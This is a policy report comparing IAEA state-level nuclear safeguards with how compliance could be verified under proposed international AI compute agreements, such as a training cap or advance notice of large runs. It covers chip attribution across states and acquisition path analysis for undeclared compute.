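# Information-driven nuclear safeguards as a model for verifying international AI agreements

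## How the IAEA came to judge whole states, and what an AI agreement would limit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their civilian nuclear programs civilian. Its measures for doing this are called safeguards. Since the early 1990s, the agency has moved from checking nuclear facilities one at a time to judging each state as a whole. It now uses all the relevant information it holds about a state, rather than a fixed checklist for each facility, to decide what to inspect and what to conclude. Specialists call this information-driven safeguards.

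Researchers, diplomats and the heads of AI companies have proposed the IAEA as a model for governing artificial intelligence. It is hard to test whether the agency's methods would work for AI, because no state has yet accepted a binding international limit on AI development. This report therefore relies on draft agreements, measurements and worked examples for AI, which it compares with some sixty years of nuclear practice.

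### What safeguards check

Safeguards begin when a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. The operator of each facility counts and measures its stock. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the resulting document, the physical inventory listing, which gives the type of material (plutonium, low-enriched uranium, spent fuel), the quantity, the exact location, the form (pellets, powder, gas, solution) and any change since the last listing. Inspectors then visit and take their own measurements. The IAEA uses both sets of figures in a material balance evaluation, a calculation meant to show whether any material is missing.

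The IAEA measures how much missing material matters by the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the making of one nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing, as Mayhew points out in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*. The IAEA used this unit in its first annual report on safeguards, which stated that no significant quantity of safeguarded material had been diverted in any of the 40 states that inspectors visited in 1976.

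The safeguards agreement determines what inspectors may examine. Early agreements covered only particular items, usually because a supplier country had made safeguards a condition of sale. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, which cover only the material in selected facilities. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, are both in this group.

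### From facilities to whole states

Safeguards specialists distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration (whether what it declared is true) and its completeness (whether it declared everything it had to). Comprehensive safeguards agreements cover "all" nuclear material, so the IAEA always had the authority to check both. But according to Mayhew, inspectors spent the first two decades mostly on declared facilities. The model text of the agreements included few procedures for checking anything else. The main one was the special inspection, which the agency formally invoked three times before 1992, each time at a location the state had already declared.

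In 1991, inspections in Iraq under a United Nations Security Council resolution uncovered a clandestine weapons program that this approach had missed. It included electromagnetic, centrifuge, laser and chemical methods of enriching uranium, as well as laboratory-scale plutonium separation. By one estimate that Mayhew cites, Iraq could have had a weapon by the autumn of 1993. Better measurements at declared sites would not have helped, because Iraq's declaration omitted the program's sites and activities. In 1992 inspectors found anomalies in North Korea's first declaration, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, affirmed that comprehensive agreements also cover undeclared material. The agency wrote its first state evaluation report, a comparison of everything it knew about one country, in 1995. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional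 Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states declare more and inspectors can visit more places. The first state-level approach, a verification plan for one particular state, came in 2001. The agency's staff have used the term "state-level concept" since 2004, and from 2012 to 2014 member states argued over whether the concept left the agency too much discretion.

To answer those member states the agency's Director General sent the Board a long clarification, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It defines the state-level concept as the general idea of looking at everything a state does and can do in the nuclear field together when carrying out safeguards there, without going beyond what that state's agreement covers. The concept has five elements:

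1. The agency sets objectives for the state. Some are common to all states with the same type of agreement. Others are technical, and come from an analysis of the routes by which this state could obtain or divert material.
2. It writes a tailor-made safeguards approach for the state and carries it out through an annual plan.
3. It takes account of state-specific factors, a closed list of six characteristics such as the state's fuel cycle and the agency's experience of working there.
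4. It evaluates all the safeguards-relevant information available to it about the state.
5. It draws and reports a conclusion about the state every year.

The fourth element gives information-driven safeguards their name and is the one outsiders tend to notice. The information comes from state reports, the agency's own activities, and all other sources, including news, scientific papers, commercial data and material from other governments. But according to the same document, counting nuclear material and verifying the count in the field "will remain at the core of safeguards implementation", and that count stays the primary basis for concluding that a state has not diverted declared material. The IAEA expected the overwhelming majority of its information to keep coming from states and its own inspections.

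The order in which the agency introduced the new methods supports the same conclusion. By 2014 it had tailor-made approaches for only 53 of the 180 states under safeguards. Each of the 53 had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force, and the agency had already satisfied itself about each state's nuclear material as a whole. So the agency first began judging whole states where the ordinary bookkeeping was in the best shape. In those states, it can check a satellite image or a tip against decades of inventories.

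AI has no equivalent system of accounting and inspection. No international body keeps an inventory of AI chips, there is no agreed way to count them, and nobody has the right to inspect a data center on behalf of other states. Anyone who wants to apply the newer, information-driven methods to AI has to explain what would replace the older accounting and inspections they build on, or how to develop both at once.

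### What there would be to count

Computers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until it performs well. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The processing power involved is called compute, and its usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much arithmetic a training run used, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

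Speed also needs a common unit, because there are many kinds of AI chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the H100-equivalent, based on the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent. Developers install thousands of such chips in data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections between them.

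People who design AI agreements are drawn to compute because it is the most physical part of AI. The chips are specialized and expensive, few firms can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained system can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

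The proxy is weaker than plutonium in two ways. First, an inspector who finds weapon-usable plutonium has found the dangerous material itself, but one who has counted every chip in a building still does not know what the chips are being used for. The same chip can serve an existing chatbot to customers or train its successor. Second, research cited by Scher and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continues, a run of a fixed size will achieve in three years what would take 27 times as much compute today. The significant quantity for plutonium depends on the physics of the bomb, so it does not shrink as software improves.

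### Two agreements as test cases

Proposals for AI agreements differ considerably in ambition, and a verification method that is good enough for one may be useless for another. Two of these proposals span much of the range.

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, is the more demanding. They believe that artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction, and they want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely. Their draft, published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, hand over the training code and data for review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese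 inspectors on site. Below 10²², a developer would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ would cover further training of models that existed before the agreement, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025 and their developers had openly released the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them.

The draft also controls hardware so that these limits can be checked. Every cluster of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility, and each state must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

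At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in roughly a week and the ban at 10²⁴ in roughly two years. Real training runs at well below full speed, so both would take longer. Hiding a single cluster of 16 therefore gains very little. But a hundred such clusters working together could in principle reach 10²⁴ in a week or two, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they share a workload over a network.

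Scher and colleagues call all these figures guesses and admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They deliberately set the ban's threshold low to leave a buffer. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

The second test case would require much less. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would not have to stop anything, but would declare in advance any training run above a specified amount of compute on covered chips. Daley gives no number for this threshold. A run above the threshold would be a violation only if its developer failed to declare it or escaped monitoring. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep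 tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare reports from those records with inventories of chips and ask for access where the evidence looked wrong.

An agreement would give the two governments warning, which Daley argues they would want only under some conditions. If both expect development to continue, and neither thinks a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, each has reason to prefer warning to surprise. If a large enough lead brings a decisive advantage, the country in front has no reason to take part, and verification does not create a common interest where none exists. Daley recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Those numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than a finding from seismology. The treaty signed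 later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

| | Cap with registration (Scher and colleagues) | Advance notice (Daley) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | United States and China |
| Forbidden | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; further training of older models above 10²³ | Large runs without declaration and monitoring |
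| To be declared | Runs above 10²²; all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Runs above a threshold still to be negotiated |
| Who checks | A technical body under a US-Chinese council, alongside each country's own intelligence | A jointly governed secretariat |

Though the two agreements differ greatly, a state with a large secret data center could violate either one, by exceeding the cap there or by failing to give notice. Undeclared compute poses the same problem for these agreements that Iraq's undeclared enrichment posed for safeguards. The cap is far more vulnerable because it covers clusters small enough to fit in a single room. Under a notice agreement with a high threshold, verifiers would need to find only large sites, which use a great deal of electricity and are hard to conceal.

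### The "IAEA for AI" debate

The comparison with the IAEA entered AI politics largely through OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2023 its co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed the agency as a model for governing AI more intelligent than people, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also backed the idea of such an agency. Altman repeated the comparison in February 2026, telling a summit in India that the world may need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

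By July 2026 the idea had become more specific, and less like the IAEA. Altman now wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Those that complied would get access to advanced models and markets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared this with two rivals' plans, both modeled on American regulators. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body like FINRA, which the US securities industry funds to police itself under federal oversight. Altman cited aviation safety rules and international financial standards as precedents, alongside the IAEA. SiliconANGLE (2026) summarized his argument that rival powers can govern a dangerous technology together, since the IAEA policed civilian nuclear energy even while the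 United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals.

Others want a less American body. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, called for an international AI agency, arguing that the technology is too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states. They published as the United Nations opened its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. All 193 member states had a seat there, and a second session is planned for New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

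These plans share the name but few of the mechanisms. A certifier that can withhold market access has leverage over companies and countries that want to trade, but much less over a government that secretly trains its own models on its own chips. The IAEA developed its whole-state methods for that sort of case.

Critics have mostly attacked the analogy itself. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, responded to the first wave of proposals by arguing that the two fields are very different. Krawec finds that such rejections usually rest on the technology, on enforceability or on the role of states. All three objections have some merit. Plutonium is scarce and can be detected by its radiation, while a trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. This difference is very damaging to an agreement about models but much less so to one about chips,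 which have to be manufactured, shipped and powered. An inspectorate can report a violation but cannot by itself make a great power stop, though this is also true of the IAEA. And private companies, not governments, train most of the leading models. Daley adds a fourth objection that is harder to answer: some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that one side might win outright offers no comparable basis for restraint.

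Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", but observes that critics dismiss the agency as a whole, even though its working methods can be considered separately and several have nothing to do with radioactivity. Krawec lists 24 tools that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards uses to evaluate states and looks for a counterpart to each, once for model development and once for compute. Krawec then assesses four kinds of feasibility for every tool: technical (how complex it would be to build), institutional (whether it needs many governments or only one actor), political (who would be willing and able to do it) and temporal (whether it could exist within a year or would take much longer).

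One IAEA tool is a database that collects news, scientific articles, social media posts and similar material, and tags it by country and facility for analysts to review. Krawec rates a public version for AI as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting, in which states give the agency more information than they have to, gets a medium rating. AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, but they decide what to include. The AI version of the physical inventory listing, a confidential list of all the hardware in a data center, gets a low rating because it needs a central authority with the power to demand it.

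Assessing the tools one at a time is a better way to argue about the analogy than comparing uranium and software in general terms. But the three ratings are almost the reverse of the tools' importance to the IAEA. Open-source collection, the easiest to copy, corroborates other evidence, while the inventory, which Krawec rates lowest, is part of the accountancy that the IAEA places at the core of its safeguards. The four scales measure how easily someone could set up a tool, not how much a verifier would learn from it. A database of press reports might exist within a year and still leave the United States and China with little idea of what the other is hiding.

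### US-China talks in late 2026

An agreement of either kind would need both the United States and China, whose governments began talking about AI again in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, amid rivalry and accusations of AI theft, officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The governments did announce that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported the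 judgment that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs. The two governments planned another round of dialogue for November.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. President Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In an interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed on one substantive point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and he defended restrictions on the chips China can buy. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

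Nothing the two governments have announced limits training, requires a declaration of chips or allows inspections. The incident channel is closer to Daley's advance notice than to a cap, but it provides for a message after something has gone wrong, while a notice agreement would require one before a large training run begins.

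## Which states and companies a whole-state assessment would cover

By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, and the great majority of those states had comprehensive agreements. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the exceptions are the five nuclear-weapon states, which have voluntary offer agreements, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which have older, item-specific agreements.

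### What each agreement lets inspectors look for

In a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country. Finding undeclared activity requires information about the whole country, which is why the IAEA developed its state-level methods around comprehensive agreements.

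Even with full legal authority, the IAEA is slow to reach a judgment about a state. If the state also has an additional protocol, the agency can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, or about 46 percent of the states that had accepted both instruments.

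Item-specific agreements cover only the material, facilities and equipment that they list, typically a reactor and its fuel. The IAEA checks that nobody diverts the listed material or misuses the listed facilities. Its rules for these agreements, *The Agency’s Safeguards System* (1968), date from a time when the main worry was that a country might use foreign nuclear assistance for military purposes. The rules also cover material that a listed facility produces, such as plutonium made in a safeguarded reactor, but not a second reactor that the state built by itself. India has put all its civilian facilities under its agreement, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project, but inspectors still have no access to its weapons program.

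The agency's only task under a voluntary offer agreement is to detect the withdrawal of material from selected facilities, except where the agreement permits it. The list of eligible facilities can be long. Britain and the United States include all their civilian facilities, though Britain reserves the right to exclude material for national security reasons. But inspectors have no mandate to ask what exists outside the list.

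The IAEA maintains that the state-level concept applies to all three groups, and formally it does, since every state gets objectives, a plan and an annual conclusion. But the IAEA acknowledges in a footnote to the same document that the phrase "State as a whole" does not apply in the same way to states without comprehensive agreements. For the United States or China, a tailor-made approach is a plan only for the selected facilities.

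### The leading powers accepted the least

The nuclear precedent for searching a whole country comes from states that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to start with the countries leading AI development, the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the American share of the global compute buildout at almost three-quarters as of May 2025.

If the two governments copied their nuclear arrangement, each would offer a list of data centers, and a verification body would choose some of them and confirm that no chips had left without notice. A government could build a large secret data center without breaking any rule. This arrangement would be useless for a cap on training, and nearly useless for advance notice of large runs, because both depend on knowing that the declarations are complete.

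The five nuclear-weapon states have narrow safeguards agreements partly because their obligations are narrow, so these agreements do not show that great powers would always refuse broader inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows these states to have nuclear weapons, so undeclared military plutonium in Nevada or Xinjiang does not violate it, and inspectors would have no reason to search for it. An AI agreement that imposed the same limit on the United States and China would give each a reason to want the other searched.

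The best counterexample is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds the United States and China on the same terms as everyone else and has an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member state. But its members, too, have all given up the weapon. Neither test-case agreement asks the United States or China to give up AI, and both would be admitting inspectors to an industry they intend to keep.

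Nuclear-weapon states have additional protocols alongside their narrow safeguards agreements, and the IAEA uses what it learns through them to strengthen its conclusions about other countries. For example, it can compare a supplier's export records with what the buyer declared. The United States is similarly a supplier of AI chips, so even a limited American declaration would help inspectors check a third country, though it would do much less to reassure China about the United States.

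### Checking a civilian program and checking a rival

The nuclear weapons specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that proposals for AI often mix two kinds of nuclear verification. They call the IAEA's checks on civilian programs intra-state verification. Arms control uses inter-state verification, in which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping to the limits they negotiated. Arms control methods vary much more than the IAEA's. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile plants from sites beside them, while the monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty works entirely at a distance.

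The distinction affects who has to prove compliance to whom. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the state that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. In arms control between two rivals, each state plays both roles. A non-nuclear state under IAEA safeguards is mainly a Prover, and the IAEA examines the evidence on behalf of everyone else.

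Daley's advance-notice agreement is arms control in its purpose and parties, since two rivals would warn each other. But what they would inspect is more like what the IAEA inspects. Missiles belong to governments and sit at military sites, whereas most large training runs take place in commercial data centers that also serve ordinary customers. The joint secretariat would have to distinguish permitted civilian work from undeclared work on the same machines.

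The cap drafted by Scher and colleagues draws more evenly on both safeguards and arms control. Its nationwide register of clusters has the scope of a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the cap would work like one for most states that joined. Between the United States and China, it would work like arms control, with inspectors from both countries on site. No nuclear agreement has required two leading powers to accept both a nationwide search for undeclared civilian assets and inspection by their main rival.

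Panda and McKeon also observe that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, even where technology set limits. For computing, technology is a serious obstacle too. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about what data centers compute could not be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort.

### Who inspects when two powers lead

Three researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament center at Uppsala University, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari count how often the parties themselves did the inspecting and how often an institution did, whether the treaty created that institution or used an existing one.

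In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Institutions carried out inspections 4.9 percent of the time in bilateral treaties and 47.4 percent in multilateral ones. The proposed explanation is mostly practical. Two states form one pair, but 20 states form 190, and mutual inspections are hard to organize on that scale. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But a treaty with many members does not automatically produce an inspectorate, since institutions did the work less than half the time even in multilateral treaties.

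These figures show who got the job, but not how well they did it. *Trust but Quantify*, a companion analysis by Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), comes closer to measuring that. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification, using factors such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scores highest at 58.69, followed by its successor New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The Biological Weapons Convention, a multilateral ban without a verification protocol, scores 18.82. Wan and colleagues conclude that multilateral settings produce weaker verification for equally dangerous weapons, and that the two superpowers did better because each had the same incentive and ability to make demands of the other.

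The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, so the exact ranking is not very reliable, but the gap between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention is too large for the weights to explain. It is less certain that symmetry explains the scores, because the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ranks fourth (48.82) even though one state accepted limits and intrusive inspection from several stronger ones. Pressure can evidently produce strong verification too. But neither the United States nor China can put the other in Iran's position, so symmetry is probably their only route to it, and a fragile one, since New START was not renewed.

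For a US-China core that other states join later, this points to two inspection arrangements under one set of rules. American and Chinese inspectors would check each other's data centers, perhaps as staff of a joint secretariat, and international inspectors would check everyone else. Argentina and Brazil provide a small-scale precedent. Their bilateral safeguards agreement has its own agency, ABACC, as the blog post *Iran response to IAEA Board report* (2025) mentions. Inspectors from each country visit the other's facilities, and the IAEA verifies both. But neither country had nuclear weapons, and the IAEA could act as an outside check, which no existing body could do for the two leading AI powers.

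Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go straight to a single new organization because they think bilateral exchanges will be insufficient once AI is global. They propose continuous remote monitoring, backed by on-site inspections. Their most useful suggestion is to let anomalies in the computing data trigger challenge inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. States have tended not to request these inspections when the suspect had a great power as its patron. An automatic trigger would help when the suspect depends on the United States or China. It could also start the procedure against either of those countries, but the suspect's government would still have to let the inspectors in.

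A two-part arrangement would have its own drawbacks. States outside the core would have less say over inspections than the two powers, and would surely object that the system was unfair. The arrangement also depends on each data center belonging to one state, which is often not the case.

### One data center, three states

The owner of AI chips, the building that houses them and the people who use them can be in different countries, whereas plutonium is in one place and can be used by whoever holds it. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how local law, ownership and the type of work affect who has power over such sites. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data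 centers in the Middle East. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the one in Bahrain because it supported American military operations, reasoning that treats the building as American because of what its computers did.

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. An American cloud company owns 20,000 H100 chips in a data center in a Gulf state. It uses 10,000 itself and rents the other 10,000 to a Chinese developer, which trains a model on them for 60 days. If the chips run at 40 percent of full speed, the training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues. The table shows how many chips a verification body would attribute to each state.

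| Rule | United States | Gulf state | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory: where the chips are | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Jurisdiction over the owner | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Control of the workload | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Any of the three | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Assigning chips by territory is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors can go to the building and the host government can let them in. But it makes the Gulf state look like a major AI power and omits the site from the assessment of China, whose developer has just trained a very large model there. If the Gulf state has not joined the agreement, none of the 20,000 chips are counted. Two governments that wanted to evade a cap could build abroad.

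Jurisdiction over the owner closes that gap, since the American company has to report its chips wherever they are. But inspectors still need the host's consent to enter, and Lawfare points out that American regulators lack jurisdiction over data centers overseas. Ownership can also be unclear. If the company put the chips into a joint venture with a Gulf investment fund, both governments might count them, or each might leave them to the other. The rule also attributes the Chinese training run to the United States.

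Assigning chips to whoever controls the workload is the only rule that identifies the developer that trained the model. It is also the hardest rule to apply, because the assignment changes whenever a lease ends, and because a customer can rent through a shell company in a fourth country. The rule assigns idle chips to nobody. "Control" is also ambiguous. The Chinese developer chooses the code, but the American company can switch off the machines, so a verifier who accepted both as control would count the rented chips twice.

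The workload rule becomes more useful as training becomes easier to spread out. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centers with little loss of efficiency. Suppose the Chinese developer splits the same run among 50 sites in different countries, with 200 chips at each. Every site does about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which requires a report under the cap agreement but stays below the ban. Each host sees a permitted run, so someone has to add up the work by customer to find the violation.

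### What the nuclear wording solves

Comprehensive safeguards agreements apply all three tests. The IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". Meeting any one test is enough, so a state cannot escape safeguards by moving an activity abroad while keeping control of it.

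Applied to the Gulf data center, the same wording produces the table's last row, in which three states are together responsible for 50,000 chips although only 20,000 exist. This overlap is harmless if the purpose is to make sure that somebody is responsible, but it makes an inventory inaccurate. The nuclear text avoids this with a separate rule for transfers. The exporting state remains responsible for material until the recipient takes over, which must happen no later than the material's arrival. The two states agree on the exact point, and a country does not become responsible merely because a shipment crosses its territory. The exporter also normally notifies the IAEA at least two weeks before packing a shipment above a set size. If the material is going somewhere without IAEA safeguards, the exporter must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer within three months.

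This could work almost unchanged for shipments of chips. It cannot deal with rental, because the chips stay where they are while a customer in another country uses them over a network. An AI agreement would do better to keep chips and training runs in separate accounts, which would never be added together, so nothing would be counted twice. The host state would be responsible for the chips on its territory, or the owner's state if the host had not joined. The developer's state would be responsible for the run, and the cloud company would have to confirm it, much as a recipient confirms a shipment of uranium. In the example, the Gulf state would have 20,000 chips in its account, China would have one run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the American company's records would connect the two.

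An assessment of China that counted only chips on Chinese soil would understate what its developers could train, so analysts would also need to estimate how much compute those developers could rent abroad. If a cloud customer's state stayed outside the agreement, the cloud company's state would have to be responsible for the customer's training run.

### States or companies

Since most leading developers are private companies, a verification body might assess them directly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international rules could concentrate on 5 to 10 very large companies. The supply chain is also narrow, with only one to three firms at many steps, whereas the nuclear goods under export control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Unlike a file on one state, a file on one cloud company would cover its chips across borders.

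Belfield nevertheless keeps the state accountable. National regulators would supervise the companies, and an international agency would monitor the regulators. Similarly, under nuclear safeguards, each state must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings with independent measurements. When the IAEA decides how much to inspect, it considers how well the national system works, including whether facility operators are independent of the officials who keep the accounts. Independence would also matter for AI wherever a government owned the data centers it was supposed to check, or relied on a company's engineers to interpret the company's records.

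Companies should not be the main subject of the assessment, because a company can be honest about its own chips and still know nothing about a secret cluster that belongs to an intelligence service. It also cannot admit foreign inspectors to a military base or promise that its government will stay within a cap. A body that assessed only the largest developers would therefore miss a secret government program like the nuclear weapons program Iraq hid in the 1980s.

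Companies can also move to unregulated countries. To discourage this, Belfield proposes barring states without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips, so a developer that moved to one would have few of them to train on. The threat of an import ban would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and its pressure on China would weaken as Chinese manufacturers improved.

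## Working out how a state could break the agreement

Besides knowing which chips count toward which state, inspectors need to know what to look for. The IAEA works that out with acquisition path analysis, which starts from what a state is technically able to do and ends with a list of things to detect.

### From a state's capabilities to things to detect

Analysts begin with the state's nuclear facilities, materials and technical skills. They list the technically plausible ways the state could obtain material for a weapon, and split each into steps. For each step, they set a technical objective, meaning an activity that inspectors should be able to detect. The analysis covers only nuclear material, not the work of building a bomb from it.

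The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared research reactor and a declared uranium conversion plant, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another. One path to plutonium in that state has four steps.

| Step | Where it happens | What inspectors have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove uranium from the conversion plant | Declared site | Diversion of declared uranium |
| Make the uranium into targets, pieces that fit in a reactor | Undeclared site | Undeclared target manufacturing |
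| Irradiate the targets, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium | Declared site | Misuse of the research reactor |
| Separate the plutonium chemically (reprocessing) | Undeclared site | Undeclared reprocessing |

Accounting at the plant and inspections at the reactor cover two of the four steps, and detecting the other two requires a search for hidden sites. Inspectors need to detect only one of the four. The IAEA classifies a 20 percent chance of detection as low in its inspection rules, but if inspectors had that chance at each step, independently, they would detect at least one step 59 percent of the time.

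The agency then ranks its objectives, giving more weight to those that concern material close to weapon use, those that cover several paths and those it can address effectively. Where possible, it names more than one measure for each objective so that it can compare their costs.

The IAEA has used this kind of analysis since the 1980s, when it wrote the Safeguards Criteria, a rulebook of inspection activities for each type of facility. The rulebook did not state the objectives behind the activities, and inspectors concentrated on completing the list. A new verification body for AI could easily make the same mistake, for example by counting visits to data centers without asking what each visit could reveal.

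According to the IAEA, path analysis involves no judgement about whether a state intends to follow any of the paths. This is partly for fairness, since the agency has promised to treat states with the same type of agreement consistently. Two states with the same facilities should therefore get similar objectives, even if one has many more enemies. It is also prudent, because a government's intentions can change much faster than its reactors. The drawback is that the most capable states get the longest lists of paths. An AI verifier using this method would probably find the most paths in the United States, which has the most compute, even if the American government sincerely meant to comply.

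Analysts must also decide how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. The IAEA's timeliness goals are based on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon, assuming it has the technical ability. The goal is one month for unirradiated material that a weapon could use directly, such as separated plutonium. It is three months for irradiated material of this kind, such as the plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs more processing, such as low-enriched uranium. These goals influence how often inspectors visit.

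### Four paths to a forbidden training run

The IAEA carries out acquisition path analysis only for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. For the nuclear-weapon states, it does a narrower diversion path analysis of how material could leave the selected facilities. An AI agreement would need the full analysis for the United States and China, because the narrower one would leave out undeclared chips.

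A state could obtain the compute for a forbidden or unannounced training run in four ways, described at the same level of generality as the IAEA's example.

| Path | What verifiers have to detect | Main class of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a declared data center | Training that the operator misdescribed or did not declare | Monitoring of the chips' work |
| Diversion of declared chips | Chips missing from a declared site, and the place they went | Inventories and inspections, then a search for hidden sites |
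| Undeclared chips from trade, domestic production or old stock | Chips that never entered a register, and the site that houses them | Factory, trade and financial records, then a search for hidden sites |
| Use of compute abroad | A developer's total computing across foreign data centers | Customer checks and usage reports from cloud companies |

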